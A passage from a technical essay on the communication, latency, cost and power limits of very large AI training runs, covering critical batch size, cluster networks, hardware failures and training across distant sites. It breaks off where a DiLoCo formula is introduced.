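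Runs beyond this size are still possible, but they cost more per unit of useful work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to decline roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much useful work. Once latency is the constraint, utilization falls in inverse proportion to the number of chips itself, so adding more chips does not increase the useful work done.

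The simulation also tested better hardware:

| Network and chips | Utilization starts to fall, dense models (FLOP) | Models with experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Links between servers as fast as those inside | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Latencies cut tenfold, unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

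For dense models, the two improvements together raise the limit about 2,500-fold, but neither achieves more than 20-fold alone.

NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 GPUs with fast links, instead of eight. If the simple calculation uses a GB300 rack as its unit instead of a server, and assumes that memory has kept pace with arithmetic, the limit rises about 200-fold, to 4 × 10^30 FLOP. That is probably too high, because the simulation reached only 4 × 10^29 with fast links between all H100s. Even so, the original limit of 2 × 10^28 looks too low for the hardware that companies now install.

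Both limits also scale with the square of the training time, so finishing in one week instead of three months would lower each by a factor of about 170. In a one-week run on H100s with 4-million-token batches, utilization would start to fall at about 10^26 FLOP, which companies have already exceeded in longer runs, and the wall would be at 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP.

### The critical batch size

In the simple calculation, a batch ten times as large raises both limits 100-fold, but larger batches help only up to the critical batch size.

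Each gradient is only an estimate, calculated from a sample of text. When batches are small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch size lets the model reach the same quality in about half as many steps, with about the same total number of tokens. Once the estimate is fairly accurate, adding more text mostly repeats what the batch already contains.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use two formulas for the trade-off:

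tokens needed = D_min × (1 + b ÷ b_crit)

steps needed = S_min × (1 + b_crit ÷ b)

D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach a given quality, S_min is the smallest number of steps, and b_crit is the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs 2 D_min tokens and 2 S_min steps. Quadrupling that batch size would cut the steps by 37.5% but require 2.5 times as many tokens. No batch size could reduce the number of steps below S_min, so a company would face a latency wall even if it were willing to waste any amount of arithmetic.

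The threshold is a convention. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) sets it at the batch size where a run needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, instead of 100% more. By the formulas above, that makes the critical batch size one-fifth as large for the same model.

### How fast batches can grow

In their simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let the critical batch size grow with the sixth root of training compute, from 4 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP to about 27 million at 2 × 10^28. They reason that a better model has less left to learn, so it takes more text to detect which changes would still improve it. Larger models also have more layers, which roughly cancels the benefit of larger batches, so the simple calculation can hold batch size and the number of layers fixed.

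Later measurements suggest that batches can grow faster. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of language models, with between 20 and 1,280 tokens per parameter. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and model size made no difference. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* had found nearly the same exponent, 0.47, with a different training method and a different definition of critical batch size.

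At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. An exponent of 0.47 for tokens is therefore an exponent of about 0.24 for compute, against 0.17 in the simulation's baseline. The gap looks small, but it compounds: a larger batch permits a larger run, and a larger run permits a larger batch. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates that the faster growth would delay the fall in utilization from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried an exponent of 0.33, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported for its own models:

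| Batch-size rule | Exponent for compute | Growth in batch with 100 times the compute | Utilization starts to fall on H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 2.2-fold | 2 × 10^28 |
| *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* | 0.24 | 3-fold | 3 × 10^30 |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | 4.5-fold | 3 × 10^33 |

The DeepSeek rule deserves the least weight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves consider it rather optimistic. According to Bergsma and colleagues, it describes the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens, rather than the critical batch size. They also found that such a rule holds only if either the number of tokens per parameter or the model size stays the same.

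Two results from 2026 also point to larger batches than the baseline allows. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps to 246 training results. The optimal batch size grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.57. The exponents in other studies that Schaipp compares range from 0.38 to 0.69. A dense run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would use about 260 trillion tokens, and Schaipp's formula gives an optimal batch of 96 million tokens for that run. The critical batch size should be larger still, but the baseline assumes only 27 million tokens.

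*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens on a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens. The loss, which measures prediction error, differed by at most 0.004 across these sizes, so even the largest batch was apparently below the critical size. The formula from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* gives a critical size of only about 0.9 million tokens for a run of that length. The critical size may therefore depend on the training method, and developers may be able to raise it by changing that method.

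All of this evidence comes from runs far smaller than the ones in question. The study by Bergsma and colleagues included a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens. Applying its results to 260 trillion tokens means extrapolating by a factor of about 2,600.

DeepSeek v3, a larger run, reportedly used batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times the 4 million in the simple calculation. With the same number of layers, a batch of that size would raise both limits about 250-fold, to 5 × 10^30 FLOP for the fall in utilization and more than 5 × 10^33 for the wall. A company's choice of batch does not show that the batch was efficient, but this one is plausible. For 15 trillion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek v3 used, the formula gives a batch of 28 million tokens at the 20% threshold. A batch of 63 million would need about 45% more training tokens than the minimum, which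 a company might accept to finish sooner.

### Depth, sparsity and longer training

Doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time per step and cuts the largest possible training run to a quarter of its size. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in parameters (an exponent of 0.27). They did not test whether wider models with fewer layers would have done as well. Epoch AI estimates that the limit would be many orders of magnitude higher if developers could keep the number of layers constant while batches grew, but it considers faster growth in batch size more likely.

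Sparse models, which send each token through only some of their experts, reach the communication limit at fewer FLOP. If a model uses one-sixteenth of its parameters for each token, the largest version that can finish training in three months has as many parameters as the largest dense model and trains on as many tokens, but takes only a sixteenth of the arithmetic. The 250-fold gain from DeepSeek v3's batch would shrink to about 16-fold in such a model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, without firm evidence, that sparsity also raises the critical batch size by the square root of the sparsity factor (fourfold here), which would exactly cancel the reduction. They also do not know whether sparse models need 20 tokens for every parameter, including the ones that a given token does not use.

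Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. This reduces the largest possible training run. With a fixed batch size and depth, latency limits training to 8.7 × 10^15 tokens in three months, regardless of the model's size. At 200 tokens per parameter, the largest model would have 4.4 × 10^13 parameters and take 2.3 × 10^30 FLOP to train, a tenth of the figure at 20 tokens per parameter.

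Training on more tokens also permits larger batches, so the number of steps grows more slowly than the number of tokens. With the same compute, a developer who uses ten times as many tokens per parameter trains a smaller model on 3.2 times as many tokens. If the critical batch size follows the 0.47 rule, it grows 1.7-fold, and the number of steps rises only 1.8-fold.

Training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter would raise the latency wall, but the model would be worse than the same compute could otherwise produce. Bergsma and colleagues found that such undertrained models are never the best choice if training time depends on total arithmetic divided by batch size. These models become the fastest option if so many chips share each layer that training time depends only on the number of steps, as it would for a company close to the latency wall.

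### When the limits would bind

The largest known training run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If growth continues from Grok 4's level at the end of 2026, runs would reach the limits after the following times:

| Limit | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years at 4-fold growth | Years at 5-fold | Years at 6-fold |
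|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization starts to fall, baseline | 2 × 10^28 | 40 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Utilization starts to fall, faster batch growth | 3 × 10^30 | 6,000 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Latency wall, 4-million-token batch | 2 × 10^31 | 40,000 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Latency wall, 63-million-token batch | 5 × 10^33 | 10 million | 11.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

On the baseline assumptions, communication would start to reduce utilization in early 2029 and stop training runs from growing in about 2033. In 2024, Epoch AI expected utilization to start falling in around three years. Its own figures, a largest run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and growth of four- to fivefold a year, imply about four years, which is close to the early 2029 estimate.

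The starting point is uncertain because companies rarely publish their training compute. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the baseline utilization limit would be less than a year away. Either companies have kept larger runs secret or growth has slowed.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that some leading models need much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the LessWrong forum, Vladimir Nesov points out that the most capable Claude models could still have used more. Nesov guesses that a pretraining run planned for January 2027 will take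 about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If training compute then grew fivefold a year, it would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in the second half of 2028.

Extrapolating from the size of existing sites gives a similar date. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months if it did nothing else. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need a site nearly six times as large to finish in the same time. If the computing capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, the rate Epoch AI measured, a site that large will exist around mid-2028.

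Companies could probably pay for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. It would cost about $20 billion on H100s running at peak speed, at the September 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. But at the same rental price, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about $1 trillion, and one at the latency wall more than $20 trillion. Unless computing becomes much cheaper, cost will stop training runs from growing before latency does.

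Growth in training compute may also slow because of limits on how long runs last. Longer runs have provided about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs rarely last more than six months because hardware and methods become outdated. Once runs stop getting longer, companies will need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth. Extending a run from three months to six would also raise the communication limits on its size fourfold.

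### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's simplifications make the limits look higher than they are in practice. It assumes that GPUs never fail, although failures become frequent in a cluster of a million chips. Its routers send each token to only one expert and give every expert the same number of tokens, so no chip has to wait for an overloaded expert. The model also assumes that most communication can overlap with arithmetic. In the production jobs described earlier, communication took up as much as 20% to 55% of each step, on far smaller clusters.

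In the model, the time for an all-reduce also does not grow with the number of chips. Epoch AI notes that a common method passes data along a branching tree, so its latency grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, though other network layouts could avoid this. The model also omits the extra tokens that large batches require. By the formulas of Bergsma and colleagues, a run at the critical batch size needs twice as many tokens as one that wastes none, which doubles the number of steps at that batch size. This would halve the size of the largest model that can be trained in three months.

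These omissions probably matter less than the assumptions that make the estimated wall too low. Doubling the number of steps lowers the wall in FLOP by half to three-quarters, depending on whether the wasted arithmetic counts, while plausible changes to the batch size raise it by a factor of 16 to 250. Newer racks also raise the utilization limit. New training methods could raise the critical batch size further, for example by using information about how the gradient changes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that such methods will become practical for the largest models.

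These limits apply only to a single pretraining run whose chips all stay synchronized. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining from the reinforcement learning that follows it, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. During reinforcement learning, many copies of a model can work on separate problems without exchanging data at every layer. A company at the latency wall could also train several models at once, or use all its chips to run the models it already had.

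## What the networks of large clusters cost and deliver

In a real cluster, unlike in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, GPUs fail and an all-reduce takes longer as the number of chips in it grows. The network also uses money and power that could have gone to more chips.

### How a tree of switches grows

A switch can pass data between any two of its ports, so one switch with 512 ports can link at most 512 chips. To link more, engineers stack switches in tiers. Each bottom switch uses half its ports for chips and half for links to the tier above, so data can leave a group of chips as fast as the chips can send it. With 512-port switches, each bottom switch serves 256 chips and each top switch connects to 512 bottom switches, so two tiers can join 512 × 256 = 131,072 chips. This takes 512 bottom switches and 256 top switches, or 3 switches for every 512 chips.

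For switches with k ports, a network with t tiers follows two formulas:

chips connected = 2 × (k ÷ 2)^t

switches per chip = (2t − 1) ÷ k

| Tiers | Chips connected with 512-port switches | Switches per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1/512 |
| 2 | 131,072 | 3/512 |
| 3 | 33.6 million | 5/512 |
| 4 | 8.6 billion | 7/512 |

Each extra tier multiplies the number of chips by 256 but adds only 2 switches for every 512 chips. Going from two tiers to three raises the number of switches per chip 1.7-fold. Under the 1.23 law, the same 256-fold increase in scale would raise a brain's white-to-grey ratio 3.6-fold.

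The fastest data-centre switches handle 51.2 terabits per second, which engineers can divide into 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second or 512 ports at 100 gigabits. A modern GPU needs 800 gigabits, so a single port on a 512-port switch is too slow for it. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft split each GPU's connection into several slower links and build a separate network, called a plane, for each link. With eight planes, a two-tier network uses 8 × 3/512 = 3/64 of a switch per GPU, or 6,144 switches for 131,072 GPUs.

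With 64-port switches, two tiers would connect only 2,048 GPUs and three tiers 65,536. A cluster of 131,072 GPUs would need four tiers, with 7/64 of a switch per GPU. Even compared with a three-tier network, a two-tier one needs only three-fifths of the switches and two-thirds of the optics, the components that convert signals between electricity and light. A three-tier network with eight planes could connect 33.6 million GPUs, about 76 times as many as Colossus 2 has. It would need no more switches per GPU than a conventional three-tier network needs for 65,536.

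### Thinner links and longer cables

In such a tree, the number of links leaving a block is proportional to the number of chips inside it, so its Rent exponent is 1. Engineers can save switches and optics by providing less bandwidth in the upper tiers if most traffic stays local. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network for more than 100,000 GPUs that provides 1/2.8 of full bandwidth both between the zones of a building and between buildings. Meta's network for Llama 3 provided only 1/7 between zones. Meta increased the relative capacity of its long links as its training runs grew, because larger runs divide the work in more ways and send more traffic between zones.

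Switch counts also leave out distance. If chips fill a floor at constant density, 256 times as many chips need a floor 16 times as wide, and the longest cables become 16 times as long. Cable length per chip can therefore grow much faster than the number of switches per chip. But fibre is cheap, at about $56 per kilometre for each fibre pair in Epoch AI's estimate for a long-distance network.

Latency is harder to reduce. Si and colleagues report that latency is about 7 times as high between racks in one zone as between two GPUs in the same rack, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. In a test by Araujo and colleagues, a tiny message took 5.1 microseconds between GPUs attached to the same bottom-tier switch and 6.5 microseconds when it passed through a second tier of switches.

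### The network's share of cost and power

The closest counterpart to a brain's ratio of white to grey matter is the share of a cluster's budget spent on its network. Epoch AI ranks networking among the three largest costs of a data centre, along with servers and the facility.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the cost of a two-tier network at about $4,390 per connected chip and a three-tier one at $7,500. This 1.7-fold increase matches what we would expect from the number of switches. Colossus 2 cost about $81,000 per chip in total, so networks at those prices would make up roughly 5% and 9% of such a site's cost. The comparison is rough because the network and site costs are for different hardware.

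Other estimates include more equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites a note by the analyst Stacy Rasgon that put networking at 13% of spending on an AI data centre and GPUs at 39%. Switches made up about 3% of total spending, and the rest of the networking share went to cables, connectors and the chips that connect servers to the network.

Some of this spending may be unnecessary. *Rail-only* (2023) calculated that a network without the links that language-model training does not use would perform as well as a standard design and cost 38% to 77% less, a saving of $117 million to $234 million.

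Power may matter more than money, because many sites have a fixed supply and every watt that the network uses is unavailable for GPUs. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, give a breakdown for a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Dividing their planning figures by the number of GPUs gives:

| Component | Watts per GPU |
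|---|---|
| GPU and its memory | 960 |
| Switches for the fast links among 72 GPUs | 261 |
| Network between racks, bottom tier | 78 |
| Network between racks, middle tier | 13 |
| Network between racks, top tier | 62 |

The network between racks takes 8–9% of the site's power. Epoch AI's estimate, based on an NVIDIA reference design, is similar, at about 9% for switches between servers and some management computers. Adding the fast links among 72 GPUs brings Meta's total for switches to about 415 watts per GPU, or 43% of what the GPU and its memory use. The full figure for the network is higher, because this total leaves out Meta's network cards and many of its optics, whose power use is confidential.

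Little of this power depends on the size of the cluster. Each GPU needs its fast links and its share of a bottom-tier switch even in a small cluster. The middle and top tiers use about 75 watts per GPU, or 4% of the site's power.

For a site with the same total power and about 108,000 H100s, Meta planned to give the network only 6% of that power. The share is smaller even though the cluster has more GPUs, so the type of chip and the speed of its links can affect it more than the number of chips does. Network power per GPU rose from about 83 watts for the H100 to about 154 watts for the GB200, but each GB200 does 2.4 times as much training, so the network's power per unit of training fell by roughly a quarter.

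### Waiting for the slowest chip

If one message in an all-reduce arrives late, the chips that need it wait, and then other chips wait for them. By the end of the step, when all copies of the model combine their gradients, the delay can reach the whole cluster.

Larger jobs give more opportunities for a delay. If each transfer has a probability p of being late, the chance that at least one of n transfers is late is:

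1 − (1 − p)^n

If one transfer in a million is late, a training step with 10,000 transfers is delayed about 1% of the time, while a step with 10 million averages about ten late transfers and is almost always delayed. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that a single training step of a large model involves many millions of transfers.

Chips can also delay one another even when the network works perfectly. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) timed about 300,000 exchanges while fine-tuning four language models on groups of four or eight GPUs. GPUs with identical work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an eight-GPU group, waiting for the slowest GPU could take up nearly 40% of the time spent on tensor-parallel communication.

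Small differences in the speed of matrix multiplication caused 78% of the waiting. The slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next, so replacing any single GPU would not have helped. Running every GPU at the same fixed clock speed reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14%.

The effect on a whole step is smaller, because communication is only part of it. In the earlier example with GB300 GPUs, tensor transfers took 0.12 seconds of a 1.28-second step. If waiting made up 40% of tensor communication time, it would add 0.08 seconds, and the chips would compute for 69% of the step instead of 73%.

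Devraj and colleagues estimate that the wait grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of GPUs. If growth is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in GPUs adds the same delay. A model they fitted to a run on 4 GPUs correctly predicted the variation in computing times on 128. A distribution with more extreme delays fitted the data better, and under it the wait would grow faster, as a power of the number of GPUs.

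More bandwidth cannot shorten the wait, but it can partly compensate by speeding up the transfers. In simulations of a 72-GPU group, Devraj and colleagues found that keeping communication below 12% of step time took 3.3 times the bandwidth estimated without counting the wait. At the highest switch capacity they tested, waiting also reduced the best group size from 96 GPUs to 56. NVIDIA plans to connect as many as 1,152 GPUs with fast links, but these results suggest that such large groups will bring diminishing returns for work that needs frequent synchronization.

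Waiting also affects the power supply. When tens of thousands of GPUs stop computing at the same time, a site's power use drops, then jumps back when they resume, which can damage equipment or destabilize the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program Meta uses to fill these gaps with dummy calculations. The calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slow training by less than 3%.

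### Sending one message over hundreds of paths

Uneven traffic in a network also causes delays. Conventional protocols send each transfer along a single path so that its packets, the small units of data a network carries, arrive in order. Several transfers can then crowd onto one link while other links have spare capacity. In a test by Araujo and colleagues with 64 GPUs, this crowding roughly halved the speed of a large all-reduce.

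In May 2026, OpenAI released Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol it developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. MRC spreads the packets of one transfer over hundreds of paths across all the planes. Each packet carries its final memory address, so the receiver can store packets in whatever order they arrive. Switches mark packets that pass through congested links, and the sender temporarily avoids those paths.

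If a packet is lost, the sender immediately stops using its path and resends the data on another. It later sends test packets to check whether the old path works again. The sender can bypass a failure within tens of microseconds, whereas a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to find new routes.

Planes also limit the damage from each failure. A failed link between tiers removes 0.4% of the capacity available to a server in a 100-gigabit plane, compared with 3% in a single 800-gigabit network. If a GPU loses one of its eight links, it keeps seven-eighths of its bandwidth. Before MRC, losing the link between a GPU and its bottom switch would have stopped the whole job.

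OpenAI has used MRC to train its recent frontier models. During training, several links between tiers failed briefly each minute, with no measurable effect on the jobs. In a run on 75,000 GPUs, one upper-tier switch stopped forwarding data and lost about 580,000 packets. Training slowed briefly, then recovered, and restarting the switch had no further effect on it.

Faults close to a GPU do more harm. In a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical component on a bottom switch repeatedly interrupted the links to three servers, and the whole job ran about 25% slower for a minute. If the optical component on the GPU's side fails, all of that GPU's links fail together and the job still stops. All these results come from the companies that built MRC, and their direct comparisons with the older protocol used small test clusters.

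### When other hardware fails

MRC cannot help when a GPU or its memory fails. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies the unexpected interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 23% of them, while switches and cables caused 5%. Another 9% were communication timeouts, which can have causes outside the network.

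In ordinary synchronized training, any of these faults stops every GPU. The cluster replaces the faulty part, reconnects all the chips and reloads the last saved copy of the model. The share of time lost is:

time lost = recovery time ÷ time between failures

With more chips, failures come more often and recovery takes longer. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for useful training.

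That estimate may be pessimistic. The smaller job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the same rate, a 100,000-GPU job with eight GPUs per server would stop about every 50 minutes. If each recovery took 10 minutes, 80% of the time would be left for training.

Meta's solution confines each failure to one copy of the model. The other copies continue training while the affected one restarts, and the restarted copy contributes gradients of zero until it catches up. In tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3, which by Meta's calculation raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Meta found no significant loss of model quality, but tested this on only 256 GPUs.

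### How much work the chips get done

For large messages, bandwidth falls little as clusters grow. When Araujo and colleagues had 42,000 GPUs exchange data with their neighbours, each connection carried up to 92 of a possible 100 gigabytes per second.

Small messages use the network's bandwidth less efficiently. With a latency of 6.5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second, latency takes up more than half the transfer time of any message under about 650 kilobytes. Splitting the same training step among more chips tends to make messages smaller.

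*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. To measure how well training scaled, the team kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens and increased the number of GPUs from 32 to 4,096, so each GPU's share of a step fell from 525,000 tokens to 4,100. With 4,096 GPUs, each one still ran at about 80% of its original speed (the strong-scaling efficiency), so 128 times as many GPUs made training about 100 times as fast.

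Reaching 80% took considerable work. Training involved many small exchanges whose latencies added up, so the engineers combined gradients into fewer, larger messages. They also found some control messages stuck in congested traffic and gave them a separate priority. Slow shared storage and a GPU driver fault, rather than communication, caused much of the early variation in speed.

A cluster can scale well while its chips run far below their peak speed. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or roughly 30% of the chip's peak. At 80% scaling efficiency, the same training on 32 GPUs would have reached only about 38%, so most of the gap between actual and peak performance existed before the engineers scaled up.

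Communication software still makes a noticeable difference on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues replaced parts of NVIDIA's communication software with their own, which shortened training steps for Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12% and made startup on 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster. Because the new software does not speed up the arithmetic, communication must have been adding at least as much time to each training step as the software saved.

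## Training across buildings and regions

A company that wants more chips than one site can power has to spread a training run over several sites. The largest sites now draw about one gigawatt. Epoch AI cites a projection that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can generate. In 2024 John Ketchum, who ran the utility NextEra, said that some places could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Utilities also worry that an AI company could go bankrupt after they have built lines for it, and a small customer is easier to replace than a huge one. Several sites in different grid regions may therefore get power sooner than one giant site.

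Each kilometre of fibre adds about 5 microseconds of delay, and links between sites usually carry less data than links within them. According to Li, Golden and colleagues, delays between zones of one building are 20–30 microseconds. Regions more than 200 kilometres apart can have delays of up to several milliseconds and an eighth of full bandwidth or less.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company linking its own data centres and volunteers pooling their chips over the internet. Companies already link their own data centres for training. Google trained its first Gemini model in several, although their number and the distances between them are unknown, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

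### Meta's runs across buildings

Since Llama 4, Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several buildings, with data-parallel traffic on the longest links. Within a building, 99% of messages arrive within 40 microseconds, compared with 85 microseconds between buildings. A signal could travel only 9 kilometres through fibre in the extra 45 microseconds, so this run provides little evidence about training across regions.

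To study longer distances, Li and colleagues connected two clusters of H100s through spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre. Transfer times mostly rose linearly with distance, and small messages slowed the most. An 8-megabyte message needs at least 2.5 milliseconds to cover 500 kilometres, which limits its transfer rate to 3.2 gigabytes per second on any link.

Lower-bandwidth links also lengthened training steps, by an amount that depended on how engineers had arranged the work. With 128 GPUs in clusters 10 kilometres apart, a program that searched for better arrangements cut step time by 9% to 54% compared with Meta's usual settings. In a simulated job on 100,000 GPUs, it cut step time by only 1% to 8%.

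The larger simulations also show why packet loss matters more over long distances. Raising the delay on each link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the delay over about 200 kilometres of fibre, lengthened a training step by 7% when data-parallel traffic crossed between buildings and by 10% when pipeline traffic did. When the network also lost 0.02% of packets, the increases were 30% and 93%. The sender detects a loss only after a round trip, and the simulated protocol then resends the missing packet and everything sent after it. In Meta's own network, packet loss is more than 20 times as high between regions as inside a building.

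Spreading packets over many paths, as MRC does, also becomes harder. The network card must track every packet in flight, and one common card can track 512 per connection, or about 2 megabytes of data. With a delay of 1,000 microseconds, that limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second. More connections would help, but they use up the card's resources.

### Two sites 1,000 kilometres apart

In 2025 NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first with all of them in Chicago and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. The two-site run ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%.

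At 2 bytes per parameter, each site had to send the other about 680 gigabytes per step. NVIDIA kept this traffic low by combining gradients in stages. The GPUs at each site first summed their gradients, with each GPU holding the totals for some of the parameters. They then exchanged these totals with the other site and shared the combined results locally. The software also split the long-distance exchange into chunks and ran it while the GPUs were computing.

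A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light takes to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre. Indirect cable routes and equipment probably account for the extra time. NVIDIA trained a large model on real hardware, so the result is good evidence that ordinary synchronized training can tolerate such a delay. But the run used only two sites and about 3% as many GPUs as Meta's.

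### A ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI designed the 4,800-kilometre network described earlier as part of a much larger hypothetical training run. The institute looked for gas power plants in the eastern United States with spare capacity, such as one in Maryland that generates only 2% of what it could in a year. It chose 23 plants with 300 to 800 megawatts available at each, and imagined a data centre beside every one. The plants' combined spare capacity could power about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days at 30% utilization, these GPUs would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

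The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds per step. The sites use data parallelism and pass their gradients around a ring network.

The gradients total 1.15 petabits at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them over the 6-petabit-per-second links, which have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, takes 190 milliseconds, and propagation adds 24 milliseconds. Even if no communication overlapped with computing, the exchange would lengthen training by less than 5%. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the servers $150 billion, so the $410 million network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

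Distance matters surprisingly little to this result. Doubling the length of the ring would add only another 0.5% to training time. Batch size matters far more, as the following calculations from Epoch AI's figures show:

| Design | Computing per step | Exchange per step | Added training time without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Twice as many parameters in total, same number used per token | 4.8 s | 0.41 s | 9% |
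| 20 tokens per active parameter instead of 500, same compute | 10.6 s | 0.98 s | 9% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 79% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens, unlimited bandwidth | 0.27 s | 0.024 s | 9% |

DeepSeek v3's largest training batch was 63 million tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion is extrapolated from the critical batch sizes reported by Bergsma and colleagues, to a dataset about 20,000 times as large as the one used to train their 3.3-billion-parameter model. If batches could not grow that far, the planned network would be much too slow, and no amount of bandwidth could bring the delay below 5% unless the exchange of data overlapped with computing. In practice much of it could overlap, so the published estimate is pessimistic in that respect.

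The design also assumes that communication within each site is a solved problem. But a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP is above the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect H100 clusters to lose utilization under their baseline assumptions, although newer racks and larger batches would raise that limit. Packet loss is a smaller concern. Epoch AI expects about one retry per exchange, adding a millisecond, because it assumes clean dedicated fibre and a protocol that resends only the missing data. Meta's simulations suggest that packet loss would be a bigger problem with a worse protocol.

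Permits could be a bigger obstacle than the cost, and every link would add a point of failure. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build the largest single sites they can find power for, and to spread a training run over many sites only when they need more power than that. It concludes that a shortage of multi-gigawatt sites is unlikely to slow AI much, which seems right if batches can keep growing.

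### Exchanging results less often

Dedicated fibre makes an exchange at every step affordable. Ordinary connections do not. Epoch AI calculates that a 10-gigabit business line with a latency of 100 milliseconds could exchange gradients within a second only for a model of up to 560 million parameters. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a Google DeepMind method that exchanges results much less often. It works as follows:

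1. Each group of chips, which Google calls a learner, starts with the same copy of the model and receives different training data.
2. Each learner trains on its own for a set number of steps, updating its parameters without consulting the others.
3. The learners calculate how far each parameter has moved since the last exchange, and average these changes.
4. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. Every learner continues from the result.

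In symbols, with M learners and parameters θ:

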